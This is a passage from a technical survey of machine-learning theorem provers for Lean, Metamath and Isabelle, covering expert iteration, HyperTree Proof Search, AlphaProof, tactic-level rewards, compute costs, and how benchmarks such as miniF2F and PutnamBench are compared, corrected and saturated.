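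Data from the searches also trained a value function. GPT-f had estimated whether a goal could be proved, while this model estimates how many more tactics the proof needs. It sorts goals into 11 classes: one for goals without a proof, one for proofs of more than 20 steps, and nine for shorter proofs. The search expands the goals with the shortest expected proofs first. This change raised the success rate on held-out mathlib theorems by less than one percentage point, but it steers the system toward short proofs.

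With one search per theorem, the share of held-out mathlib theorems proved rose from 46.7% to 56.3% after the first retraining, which also introduced the value function. Eight more rounds brought it to 62.6%. This later growth was logarithmic, at roughly two percentage points with each doubling of the number of rounds. If this trend held, the next two points would take about nine more rounds.

The model had already learned from human proofs of all the training theorems, but its own proofs still helped. In the last round, more than 90% of the training data came from the model's searches. Over the rounds, the number of training theorems it could prove grew from 17,390 to 19,476, and the average proof shrank from 4.8 steps to 4.0. Polu and colleagues also ran a control that kept searching with the same model without retraining it. The control's total of proved theorems grew more slowly, even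 after they adjusted for the computing time that retraining would have used.

### Statements of graded difficulty

Mathlib's theorems vary in difficulty, which makes it hard to tell whether the prover progresses from easier statements to harder ones. Polu and colleagues therefore wrote a program that generates inequalities by combining well-known ones, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, at depths from 0 to 6. It produced 5,600 statements without proofs, 800 at each depth. They gave the model proofs of only 100 other inequalities, all of depth 1.

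Over the rounds, the retrained model proved only 6 of the 800 statements at depth 6. The control without retraining proved none, however often it searched. The retrained model had no example of a proof at that depth, so it must have learned to prove these statements from its proofs of easier ones.

They then tried the same method on competition problems. Mathlib consists mostly of general theorems and has few exercises, and a model trained on it improves slowly on miniF2F. The first retraining had raised the single-search score on the miniF2F validation problems only from 28.4% to 28.5%. So the team formalized 327 exercises by hand, 302 from two textbooks for school competitions and 25 from the MATH collection, and made sure none was in miniF2F. The model had eight attempts at each exercise in every round. The table gives the share of problems proved in 64 attempts.

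| Model | mathlib test | miniF2F validation | miniF2F test |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first retraining | 73.7% | 41.2% | 33.6% |
| Eight more rounds on mathlib | 77.1% | 44.1% | 35.2% |
| Eight more rounds on mathlib, inequalities and exercises | 76.3% | 47.3% | 36.6% |

The added statements helped on competition problems and slightly hurt on mathlib. The gain was clear on the validation problems but small on the miniF2F test set, where the added statements led to three or four more solved problems and all eight rounds together to about seven. Part of the reason may be that the model proved only 100 of the 327 exercises. Polu and colleagues suspect that the set had too few statements at each level of difficulty, so the prover ran into a gap between problems it could solve and harder ones.

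The full run took about 2,000 days of computing on an Nvidia A100 GPU. The prover still could not reliably chain more than two or three steps that needed nontrivial mathematical reasoning.

### Training while the search runs

In expert iteration, the model that searches stays the same until the round is over. Lample and colleagues, who built HyperTree Proof Search, did away with rounds. In their system three kinds of programs run at the same time:

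- A controller hands out statements and draws the search settings for each attempt.
- Provers search for proofs and send training examples to the trainers.
- Trainers update the model without pause, and the provers fetch the newest version every five minutes.

The examples are stored in two fixed-length queues, one for proof steps and one for value estimates. Each new example replaces the oldest, so the model always trains on recent searches. Human proofs remain in the training data throughout.

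To measure the effect of frequent updates, Lample and colleagues let the provers fetch a new model every five minutes, every hour or every six hours in their Equations environment. With more frequent updates, the prover improved faster and reached a higher final performance. In Metamath, they compared a constantly updated model with a fixed one, given the same number of attempts. The fixed model leveled off at 66% of the validation theorems, while the updated model had exceeded 74% after seven days and was still improving.

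### Why the shortest proofs

A finished search leaves a large graph of goals and tactics, and the trainers must choose which parts to train on. AlphaZero learns from every position it visited often, weighting each move by how strongly the search favored it. Lample and colleagues compared this rule with four others that use only steps from finished proofs. In Metamath, the prover had eight attempts at each theorem. The Equations column counts the identities the prover proved at least once during training.

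| What the model learns from | Metamath validation | Metamath test | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal visited often | 51.6% | 54.4% | 37.5% |
| All proofs of the theorem | 57.4% | 54.8% | 37.5% |
| The shortest proof of the theorem | 68.6% | 57.4% | 71.3% |
| All proofs of every solved goal | 61.2% | 57.2% | 40.6% |
| The shortest proof of every solved goal | 65.0% | 58.8% | 78.1% |

Keeping only the shortest proofs nearly doubled the score in Equations, from 40.6% to 78.1%. This is probably because a successful search usually finds several proofs, and the longer ones contain valid but unnecessary steps, such as rewriting a term that the short proof never changes. A model trained on those steps would propose more of them, giving the next search more unnecessary steps to explore. The effect is much smaller on Metamath's test theorems, where all five rules score between 54.4% and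 58.8%.

In Metamath and Equations, the shortest proof is the one with the fewest steps. In Lean, a single tactic can replace many others, so the program keeps the proof that takes the least processor time.

*NanoProof*, the small open prover for Lean 4, goes further and removes unnecessary steps from its proofs before it learns from them. The program takes out each step in turn, connects the rest of the proof to the goal before that step and runs that part again in Lean. If the proof still works, the program leaves the step out. In a typical run this shortened 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic. During training the program also renames hypotheses at random and shuffles their order, so the model can't rely on names.

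### Practiced statements and held-out ones

A prover can practice on a statement without a human proof of it. Lample and colleagues' prover practiced this way on the validation theorems from Metamath's library but not on the test theorems, so its scores on the two sets measure different things.

| Metamath model | Validation, 8 attempts | Validation, 32 attempts | Test, 8 attempts | Test, 32 attempts |
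|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proofs only | 61.0% | 65.4% | 55.8% | 61.2% |
| After online training | 81.0% | 81.2% | 65.6% | 72.4% |

The figure most often quoted for this system, 82.6%, is the cumulative rate, the share of validation theorems that the prover proved at least once during training. The paper's abstract gives it alongside the 65.4% that the untrained search reached in 32 attempts. On theorems the prover had not practiced on, its success rate rose from 61.2% to 72.4%. The paper's text reports a rise from 55.8% to 65.6% with 32 attempts, but its table lists those numbers under eight attempts. The table is probably right, because the same passage of the text gives 61.2% for the model trained on human proofs.

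A cumulative rate is a fair measure when the goal is to prove as many statements as possible from a fixed list, since every proof is valid and the prover had to find each one. In Equations, the main run cumulatively proved 91.3% of the textbook identities, compared with at most 36% before the prover learned from its own searches. One of the new proofs, of sinh(x/2) = sinh(x)/√(2(1 + cosh x)), took 82 steps. But a cumulative rate gives little information about how the prover will do on a new theorem, so comparisons between provers need held-out scores.

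The held-out comparison with Polu and colleagues uses the miniF2F test set. Both teams trained their provers on the same 327 exercises, and every score is for 64 attempts.

| Prover | Practice | A100 days | miniF2F test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-f | mathlib, inequalities, exercises | 2,000 | 36.6% |
| HyperTree Proof Search | none | 50 | 35.3% |
| HyperTree Proof Search | mathlib, exercises, 1 day | 230 | 38.9% |
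| HyperTree Proof Search | mathlib, exercises, 7 days | 1,620 | 40.6% |
| HyperTree Proof Search | miniF2F validation problems | 1,360 | 41.0% |

After seven days HyperTree Proof Search led GPT-f by four percentage points, or about ten problems, and it was already ahead after one day with about a ninth of the GPU time. The table leaves out the processor time that Lean needs. Half of the statements that Lample and colleagues sampled were exercises, so each exercise came up about 250 times on the first day, compared with eight attempts per round for GPT-f. HyperTree Proof Search solved 110 of the 327 exercises after one day and 139 after seven, compared with GPT-f's 100, but most of the exercises remained unsolved.

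In the last row, the prover practiced on the miniF2F validation problems themselves and proved 58.6% of them at least once, yet its test score hardly changed. Lample and colleagues concluded that searching through the existing collections would not be enough in the long run, and that provers would need a way to generate new theorems.

### AlphaProof's 80 million statements

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof got its new statements from problems written in ordinary language. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a version of the language model Gemini, fine-tuned for the task, translated about a million of these problems into about 80 million Lean statements, or about 80 versions of each. The problems ranged from middle-school exercises to olympiad questions.

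The translator got about 60% of its test problems right on the first try, according to a summary of the paper by Hubert and colleagues. AlphaProof can still use many of the wrong translations because it tries to disprove statements as well as prove them. If a mistake makes a statement false, the disproof is still valid mathematics that Lean can check, and the model can learn from it just as well as from a proof.

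AlphaProof's network is an encoder-decoder transformer with 3 billion parameters, five times the size of the one in HyperTree Proof Search. Like HyperTree Proof Search, AlphaProof uses a search based on AlphaZero's, and Lean checks each tactic. After training on human proofs, AlphaProof kept searching for proofs and disproofs and trained on each one that Lean accepted.

*NanoProof* describes a prover that closely follows AlphaProof's design. The reward for a proof is minus its depth, meaning the length of its longest branch, which again favors short proofs. This reward also favors proofs that split into independent parts, because an extra branch doesn't lower the reward unless it is longer than the others. A program called the matchmaker picks the next statement to try. After a few attempts at a statement, the matchmaker lowers that statement's weight if the prover has always succeeded or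 always failed, so most of the effort goes to statements at the edge of the prover's ability.

*NanoProof* estimates that AlphaProof used more than 10,000 times as much computing as its own prover, and at least 100 times as much as HyperTree Proof Search. These estimates are rough and come from published hardware figures, some of which are incomplete.

### Training on variants of one problem

Even with 80 million statements, the hardest problems can lie beyond everything the prover has practiced on. Every search fails, and more searches bring in nothing to learn from. AlphaProof's answer is to make easier statements out of the problem itself, a method that Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning:

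1. The system generates a very large number of variants of the problem, up to millions.
2. It runs the training loop again, but only on the problem and its variants, instead of the general collection.
3. It goes on until it finds a proof of the original problem or the time runs out.

Rute (2024), writing on the Lean community's chat server, relayed examples of problem variants that DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli had given in an interview. If a problem is about all numbers, a variant may restrict the claim to even numbers, rational numbers, or numbers below some bound. A prover that can do the even case may have found a step that also works in general, and training on that proof makes it more likely to try the step on the full problem.

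The method's solve rate was about 15 percentage points higher than that of search alone, according to the summary of the paper by Hubert and colleagues. Some of that gain may come from the amount of computing used, since training on one problem can take days.

### The 2024 Olympiad

In 2024, an AI system reached medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad for the first time. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five contestants solved. A second system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving its formal version. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

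Each problem is worth seven points, so the systems scored 28 out of 42, and AlphaProof earned 21 of those points. A gold medal required 29 points, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, both past gold medalists, graded the solutions by the contest's rules.

The systems worked under different conditions from human contestants. People translated the problems into formal language instead of leaving this to the unreliable translator. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours, while the systems finished one problem within minutes but needed up to three days for others. During that time, AlphaProof trained on variants of the contest problems. However, it had to find the answers as well as prove them. According to Google DeepMind, it generated candidate answers and then tried to prove or disprove each one in Lean.

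### Rewarding the whole proof or each step

AlphaProof runs every tactic in Lean before choosing the next, so its training data consists of steps that Lean has already checked. A model that writes whole proofs, such as DeepSeek-Prover-V2, usually gets a single pass-or-fail result for the entire proof. If the ninth step of a ten-step proof fails, training makes no distinction between that step and the eight valid ones before it.

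Lean knows more than that, since it reports where each error is. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, used these reports as extra rewards. They started from a common training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes a group of proofs of the same theorem, and a proof gets reward 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 if not. Every token of proof i then gets the same advantage, a number that makes the token more probable if it is positive and less probable if it is negative:

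$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Kim and Yun also give each tactic its own score. In an accepted proof, every tactic scores 1. In a rejected proof, the tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the faulty tactic and everything after it score −0.1. The later tactics get this score even if Lean reports no error in them, because they build on a broken proof. Kim and Yun subtract the group's mean reward from each tactic's score and add the result only to the tactic's first token. That token is usually part of the tactic's name, such as `intro` or `apply`, and largely determines the kind of step.

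Suppose that a group has eight proofs and Lean accepts two. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, which gives these advantages:

| Tactic | From the whole proof | From the tactic | First token in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In an accepted proof | 1.73 | 0.75 | 2.48 |
| In a rejected proof, before the first error | −0.58 | −0.30 | −0.88 |
| In a rejected proof, from the first error on | −0.58 | −0.35 | −0.93 |

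A correct step in a rejected proof still becomes less likely, though by slightly less than a faulty one. The tactic scores make a clearer difference when Lean rejects all eight proofs. The ordinary advantages are then all 0, so the model learns nothing from the group, but the tactic scores still differ, at −0.05 and −0.1.

The experiments used two 7-billion-parameter models that write proofs without reasoning in ordinary language. Both had already been trained on data from STP, a project in which a prover trains on its own conjectures. The table gives the share of test problems solved in 64 attempts.

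| Reward | STP, miniF2F | STP, ProofNet | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, miniF2F | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 56.7% | 19.1% | 57.2% | 17.7% |
| Whole proof only | 57.9% | 19.0% | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Tactics only | 56.8% | 17.9% | 57.8% | 17.6% |
| Both | 59.2% | 19.0% | 57.8% | 18.5% |

Combining tactic scores with the ordinary reward was best or tied for best among the three rewards in every comparison. It added almost no computation, since Lean has to check the proofs anyway. But the gains were small. The largest was 2.5 points, or about six miniF2F problems, and the ordinary reward alone achieved half of that gain. On ProofNet, the STP model did no better than before the extra training. With tactic scores alone, the model stopped improving early, apparently because it was not rewarded for finishing a proof.

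Other tests, all with the STP model, varied the details:

| Version | miniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 59.2% | 19.0% |
| Tactic score on every token of the tactic | 57.8% | 18.1% |
| Tactic score on the last token | 57.5% | 17.7% |
| Later tactics judged separately from the first error | 58.2% | 18.3% |
| Without subtracting the group's mean | 57.4% | 18.3% |
| Same penalty before and after the error | 58.7% | 18.1% |

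The last row matters most for the idea behind the method, because with equal penalties the training no longer distinguishes good steps from bad ones in a rejected proof. The miniF2F score fell by half a point, about as much as scores vary between runs, and with 32 attempts it was slightly higher than the full method's. Much of the gain may therefore come from the extra weight on the tokens that name tactics, and less from Lean's check of each step. The ProofNet score fell by about a point, which is somewhat stronger evidence that the checks help.

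The time limit for checking a proof also affected what the model learned. A five-second limit rejected even fairly simple proofs, but a 15-second limit worked better overall than a 30-second one. Kim and Yun think that the 15-second limit pushes the model toward concise proofs, which would fit what Lample and colleagues found when they kept only the shortest proofs. Nobody has yet shown how to extend the method to models that reason at length before they write a proof, since Lean can't check reasoning in ordinary language.

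## How the systems compare

The seven central provers date from 2020 to 2023, and systems from 2025 and 2026 have overtaken all of them. The last column of the table gives the largest budget each of the seven had for one theorem in its standard tests.

| Prover | Proof assistant | Writes | Search | Source of premises | After an error | Training data | Budget per theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
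| GPT-f (2020) | Metamath | one step | best-first, over goals | memory | drops the step | library proofs, then its own in two rounds | 32 attempts of 256 expansions |
| PACT (2021) | Lean 3 | one tactic or a chain | best-first, over states | memory | drops the step | mathlib tactics and pieces of proof terms | 512 expansions, 10 minutes |
| Thor (2022) | Isabelle | one step or a hammer call | best-first, over states | Sledgehammer | drops the step | Isabelle proofs with hammer calls marked | 300 queries, 500 seconds |
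| HyperTree Proof Search (2022) | Metamath, Lean 3 | one step | tree search with visit counts and a value model | memory | drops the step | library proofs, then its own, continuously | 32 attempts of 10,000 expansions (Metamath) |
| Baldur (2023) | Isabelle | a whole proof | none | memory and the preceding text of the file | a second model rewrites the proof | Isabelle proofs and its own failures | 64 proofs |
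| ReProver (2023) | mainly Lean 3 | one tactic | best-first, over states | a trained retriever | drops the step | mathlib tactics with their premises | 10 minutes |
| COPRA (2023) | Lean 3, Rocq | one tactic | depth-first | keyword search | puts the error in the next prompt | none beyond GPT-4's own | 60 queries, 10 minutes |

Training compute varies even more than the budget for a proof. ReProver's two networks took 120 GPU hours to train, or five days on one GPU. The seven-day Lean run of HyperTree Proof Search took 1,620 A100 days, over 300 times as much. Most of that went into practice, with 200 of the 232 GPUs running proof searches and 32 updating the model. ReProver never practiced on its own proofs, so its training is more comparable to that of HyperTree's model before practice, which Lample and colleagues put at 50 A100 days. COPRA needed no training of its own because it used GPT-4,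 which OpenAI had already trained.

### Three groups on common ground

No single test covers all seven provers. Six of them fall into three groups, and the provers in each group use the same proof assistant and take their test theorems from the same source.

| Test | Prover | Attempts | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metamath library, test theorems | GPT-f | 32 | 56.2% |
| | HyperTree Proof Search | 32 | 72.4% |
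| Isabelle, PISA | Baldur | 64 proofs | 47.9% |
| | Thor | 1 | 57.0% |
| | Thor or Baldur | both budgets | 65.7% |
| miniF2F test, Lean | GPT-f, retrained for Lean | 64 | 36.6% |
| | HyperTree Proof Search | 64 | 40.6–41.0% |
| | ReProver | 1 | 25.0% |
| | COPRA | 1 | 26.6% |

In Metamath, HyperTree Proof Search leads by 16 points, a gap that the different choice of test theorems can't easily explain. It also had a far larger search budget and more practice, so the lead can't be credited to its search method alone.

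Thor scores nine points higher than Baldur on PISA, but the combined score matters more to a user who can run both. The figures from First and Ringer imply that both provers succeed on about 39% of the theorems, only Thor on 18%, only Baldur on 9%, and neither on about a third. Thor had Sledgehammer's external provers and Baldur had a model more than ten times as large, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either Sledgehammer or whole-proof generation.

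On miniF2F, GPT-f and HyperTree had 64 attempts at each problem, while ReProver and COPRA had one. Thakur and colleagues report that GPT-f scores 29.6% with a single attempt, so the other 63 attempts raised its score by seven percentage points. COPRA, which prompts GPT-4, scored 29.9% on its one attempt when it had retrieved lemmas and informal proofs, about one problem more than GPT-f. COPRA therefore roughly matched GPT-f, which had gone through some 2,000 A100 days of practice in Lean.

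HyperTree's abstract reports an improvement "from 31% to 42%" on miniF2F-curriculum, the 327 exercises that both provers practiced on. These figures count exercises proved during training, so they do not belong in this comparison. On the miniF2F test problems, the improvement was from 36.6% to 41.0%.

PACT proved 48.4% of a set of 3,071 mathlib theorems on which none of the other six provers was tested. ReProver's 51.2% also comes from mathlib, but from a different sample of a later version of the library.

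### Why the groups do not form one ranking

Thor's 57.0% and HyperTree's 41.0% come from different theorems, and proof assistants also differ in the automation they provide. Isabelle has Sledgehammer, Lean has tactics such as `nlinarith`, and Metamath has neither. For this reason, Thakur and colleagues do not consider Lean and Isabelle provers directly comparable. Zheng and colleagues ran one method on the same problems in Metamath and in Lean and found that the difference in automation can have a large effect.

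Scores on different samples from the same library can be misleading to compare. ReProver scores about three points higher on its mathlib sample than PACT does on its own. But the tactic `tidy`, which uses no model, proves 23.8% of ReProver's sample, while a search through a fixed list of tactics proves only 9.9% of PACT's. PACT is therefore 38 points above its baseline, and ReProver is 27 above its own. The baselines are different methods, so these margins do not show that PACT is better, but they do show that ReProver's three-point lead is not evidence for either system.

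The systems also differ in software version. Older Lean provers worked in Lean 3 and newer ones in Lean 4, and mathlib has changed throughout. A newer mathlib may contain a lemma that earlier provers had to prove from scratch, or may have renamed one that a model learned. In 2026, Leang and colleagues still used Lean 4.9.0 because earlier whole-proof provers had used a similar setup. This makes their comparison with those provers fairer, though the version was already old.

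### The unit of cost

A pass@k score specifies the number of attempts but not their size. This matters when comparing COPRA and ReProver. Each had one ten-minute attempt per problem, and COPRA proved 65 problems while ReProver proved 61. Thakur and colleagues' pass@k-with-n-queries also specifies the size of an attempt by counting model queries, each of which produces one candidate step.

| Prover | Queries per problem, at most | miniF2F test |
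|---|---|---|
| ReProver without retrieval | 1,076 | 22.1% |
| ReProver | 3,751 | 25.0% |
| Llemma, 34 billion parameters | 3,200 | 25.8% |
| Llemma, 7 billion parameters | 3,200 | 26.2% |
| COPRA | 60 | 26.6% |

Llemma is an open language model further trained on mathematical text. The top four scores are within four problems of each other, effectively a tie, but COPRA used only about a sixtieth as many queries as the other three were allowed.

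The order depends on counting queries. ReProver proposes 64 candidates for each state, so 3,751 queries correspond to about 59 states, and its search was no larger than COPRA's when measured in states. Thakur and colleagues also tried ReProver with 16 and 32 candidates per state, and 64 gave the best result, so they did not handicap ReProver by choosing 64.

ReProver is probably cheaper to run than COPRA. Its generator has 299 million parameters and runs on one GPU, while GPT-4, which COPRA uses, was too expensive for a full run on the CompCert theorems. COPRA takes less time per proof found, so which prover is more efficient depends on which resource is scarce.

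The same question applies to whole-proof provers. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 86 PutnamBench problems with 184 attempts, each containing a proof and up to two corrections. Leang and colleagues' Pythagoras-Prover solved 88 with 1,024 separate proofs and no corrections. By their token counts, Goedel-Prover-V2 wrote up to about 11.7 million tokens per problem and Pythagoras-Prover 19.2 million, so Goedel-Prover-V2 appears to use less compute.

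But a model that corrects a proof has to process the failed attempt while it writes the new one. Leang and colleagues estimate that work with a formula they call effective token complexity. If the input has m tokens and the model writes a tokens, then

$$\text{ETC}(m,a) = ma + \frac{a(a+1)}{2}.$$

The first term counts attention from new tokens to the input, and the second counts attention from new tokens to earlier output. Summed over all attempts, the total is about 1.95 × 10¹¹ for Goedel-Prover-V2 and 1.85 × 10¹¹ for Pythagoras-Prover. By this measure, the two use nearly equal computation, and Pythagoras-Prover solves two more problems. The formula describes an idealized model and ignores the number of parameters, and running time on real hardware is not proportional to it. It also comes from the team that built Pythagoras-Prover, the prover it favors. Still, it accounts for attention,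 which plain token counts omit.

### Rules for a fair comparison

Recent papers have settled on some controls that most of the early comparisons lacked.

- **One model for every agent.** The experiments in *ProofEvolve* (2026) use Claude Opus 4.8 in all the agents they compare, with one version of Lean and of mathlib. Otherwise a better agent and a better model look the same.
- **Several runs.** The same experiments average three runs. Asher and colleagues ran seven models once each on 52 lemmas and found that a single run could not put scores of 49, 51 and 52 in order.
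- **A rule for failures outside the prover.** Asher and colleagues counted network timeouts as failures, and two DeepSeek models lost three lemmas each to connection problems. They set aside runs made while the library search was down. Either decision can move a model by several places in a close ranking.
- **A check of the final file.** Leang and colleagues accept a proof only if Lean compiles it without gaps and the original statement appears in it word for word. The *ProofEvolve* experiments also check the list of axioms again.
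- **The number of problems, with the version.** PutnamBench has grown from 640 problems in Lean to 672. Hilbert's 462 solved problems are 70.0% of the 660 in an intermediate version and 68.8% of the current total.

Copying figures between papers also introduces errors. Requena and colleagues list Hilbert's single-attempt score on PutnamBench as 45.9% in their text and 55.9% in their table. Their own agent scored 54.7%, so it is either about nine points ahead of Hilbert or about one point behind. They treat the two as nearly equal, which matches the table. Their agent clearly used fewer tokens, at 4.2 million per problem compared with 1,880 million for Hilbert by their count.

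### Wrong statements in the tests

A test problem with a faulty formal statement can make a prover's score too low or too high. No prover can solve the problem if the statement is false, and a prover gets credit for an easier problem if the statement is weaker than the original.

miniF2F has had both kinds of fault for years. Besides the eight wrong formalizations that Cao and colleagues found with DSP+, the audit by Ospanov and colleagues turned up errors in the English text. Some English versions give a wrong answer, and some give no answer although the formal version contains one.

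Multiple-choice questions cause a subtler mismatch. A contestant has to pick one of five options, but a prover given a formal statement that contains the right answer only has to prove it. Ospanov and colleagues therefore published two corrected sets of the same 488 problems. In v2s, the informal and formal statements both give the answer. In v2c, the competition set, the formal statement lists the options or leaves a `sorry` where the prover must put the answer. This makes v2c harder, so scores on the two sets are not directly comparable. Leang and colleagues measured Pythagoras-Prover's 93.0% on a third version, revised by the Kimina team.

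PutnamBench also had faults, though fewer. While the company Logical Intelligence ran its prover on the benchmark, the prover compared the Lean statements with the English ones and proposed corrections to 28 of the 672. People at the company checked each correction, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted all of them, according to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026). Earlier provers had worked on the old versions of these problems, which make up about 4% of the benchmark.

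*Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a growing collection of open problems in Lean, counts 291 corrected statements. It sorts the errors by whether they arose in translating a clear text, in a text that left out a detail, or in the source itself. Two types of translation error, misrepresentation and semantic errors, make up 83% of the total, so a more careful translator could have avoided most of the errors. The project now regularly has AI provers attempt the statements and revises those with suspiciously easy solutions.

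### Problems the model may have seen

miniF2F takes its problems from well-known contests, and their solutions have been on the web for years. A model can have read the English solution, the formal proof or both. Formal proofs for some of the test problems are also public, and Thakur and colleagues could rule out copying only for those.

When Tsoukalas and colleagues released PutnamBench, they argued that direct contamination was impossible because nobody had written formal proofs of its problems. That was a good argument in 2024 for models that struggled to write Lean, but it does not cover the English solutions, which give a strong model most of what it needs. The argument also cannot last, because every successful prover creates some of the missing formal proofs, and any that become public can enter later training data.

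The Putnam experiment in *Beyond the Library* (2026) cut off the agents' internet access so they could not look up proofs. It used only 32 randomly chosen problems, so each one changes the score by about three percentage points. Blocking the internet also doesn't stop a model from recalling proofs it learned in training.

Leang and colleagues changed the problems instead. They had a model rewrite each miniF2F test statement in five ways, for example as a generalization or with other numbers, and kept the two versions that differed most from the original. Every prover did worse on the resulting 488 statements:

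| Prover, 32 attempts | miniF2F test | Rewritten statements |
|---|---|---|
| Pythagoras-Prover, 32 billion parameters | 89.8% | 85.0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32 billion parameters | 88.1% | 83.6% |
| Pythagoras-Prover, 4 billion parameters | 86.1% | 83.2% |

Memorization would produce such a drop, but so would harder problems. Leang and colleagues checked that the new statements were well formed, but a well-formed statement can still be false, and a false one lowers every prover's score. Pythagoras-Prover had also trained on statements rewritten by the same method. The drops were small, at three to five points, and provers that relied mostly on memorized proofs should have lost far more.

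New or secret problems give the strongest protection against a model having already seen the solutions. Vals AI's ProofBench keeps its 100 test theorems private. According to Epoch AI, they are at advanced undergraduate and graduate level, and a model gets up to 40 turns with library search. Recent contests supply new problems. The system in Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* had solved eight of the 12 Putnam problems by the end of the competition on December 6, 2025, and it solved the other four in the following days. Only the first eight solutions certainly came before other people's solutions could circulate. The first three problems took the system 110 to 185 minutes each and six to eight million tokens.

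### PutnamBench in 2026

When PutnamBench appeared in 2024, the methods that Tsoukalas and colleagues tried proved less than 1% of its problems combined. GPT-4o, with ten attempts, solved one problem in each proof assistant. By August 2026, a prover had solved all the problems in the benchmark.

| Prover | Date of result or listing | Solved, of 672 | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | January 2026 | 86 | 184 attempts |
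| Pythagoras-Prover | June 2026 | 93 | 2,048 attempts |
| Hilbert | January 2026 | 462 | 1,840 attempts on average |
| Aleph Prover, $100 limit | January 2026 | 500 | $23 on average |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | January 2026 | 581 | 10 days on an H20 chip per problem |
| Aleph Prover, $400 limit | January 2026 | 637 | $54 on average |
| Aleph Prover, $1,400 limit | January 2026 | 668 | $68 on average |
| EasyProver | October 2026 | 669 | a general-purpose model without further training |
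| Aleph Prover | August 2026 | 672 | $74 on average, $1,469 at most |

The January figures come from Requena and colleagues' copy of the public leaderboard. Aleph's three entries there show how much a system's rank depends on its budget. Aleph solved 137 more problems when its budget rose from $100 to $400, and another 31 when it rose to $1,400.

For the complete run in August, Logical Intelligence budgeted $100 for each problem and restarted the unsolved ones with $300, then $1,000. A last run added up to $500 for the few that remained. The cheapest problem cost nine cents. The whole benchmark cost $49,714, including failed attempts but excluding those made on faulty statements before they were corrected. On average, a proof took about six hours, 18 lemmas, 924 lines of Lean and 2,538 calls to the checker, though one problem took 37,061 calls. The total of 672 therefore reflects repeated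 attempts and spending as well as skill, and isn't comparable to a count of problems solved in one run.

Other provers soon joined Aleph at the top. Asher and colleagues cite leaderboard entries from August and September 2026 in which four provers score 672 with the answers supplied. A fifth, Midas Prover, scores 672 without them, which is harder.

Amazon's EasyProver scored slightly lower, but its result bears most on how to build a prover. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, built it around a general-purpose model that they did not train further. Agents split a theorem into parts, hand each part to another agent with its own context, and try many tactics in parallel. EasyProver proved 669 PutnamBench problems and the formal versions of all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, so specialized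 training is evidently no longer necessary for this kind of problem. The small trained models in the table proved only 86 and 93 problems, but they cost much less to run.

### Which tests still separate provers

miniF2F is saturated. Requena and colleagues already described AlphaProof as having saturated it, and by 2026 Xu and colleagues' agent solved every problem in one attempt. PutnamBench has now gone the same way, and only cost, time and the handling of answers still distinguish the leaders. The algebra set FATE-M is close behind, with 98% for Requena and colleagues' minimal agent.

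Provers are also nearing perfect scores on tests of program verification. EasyProver settled 597 of 600 conditions in the NTP4VC set and all 189 tasks in the VERINA set, either by proving the statement or by showing that it is false. Both sets include false statements, so a prover that can only prove true ones could not reach 100%.

Ganguly and colleagues therefore built a harder test, Aegis, from competitive programming problems. A pipeline writes solutions in Rust, translates them into Lean and generates statements about what the programs do. EasyProver proved 1,054 of a sample of 2,000 statements (52.7%), with 30 minutes for each. Some of the generated statements are false, so even a perfect prover would score below 100%.

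The systems also have room to improve on harder mathematics. On FATE-X, the most advanced level of the FATE algebra problems, Seed-Prover 1.5 proved 33% and Requena and colleagues' agent proved 24%, though both results predate the strongest current models. On FATE-H, one level down, they proved 80% and 66%. The open conjectures that Adamczewski and Bloom collected are much harder still, and two of the 68 have been resolved.

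Lean's developers run a leaderboard, lean-eval, with problems that fall between contest problems and open problems. It asks for formal proofs of results that are mostly already proved on paper and whose statements need little beyond mathlib's definitions. The problems were meant to be largely out of reach of public models at launch. Anyone can submit new problems, and a tool called comparator checks each solution against the trusted statement. Axiom Math's prover led the ranking with 264 problems solved. Participants submit their own solutions without a common budget, so the ranking shows what they have proved but not how efficiently.
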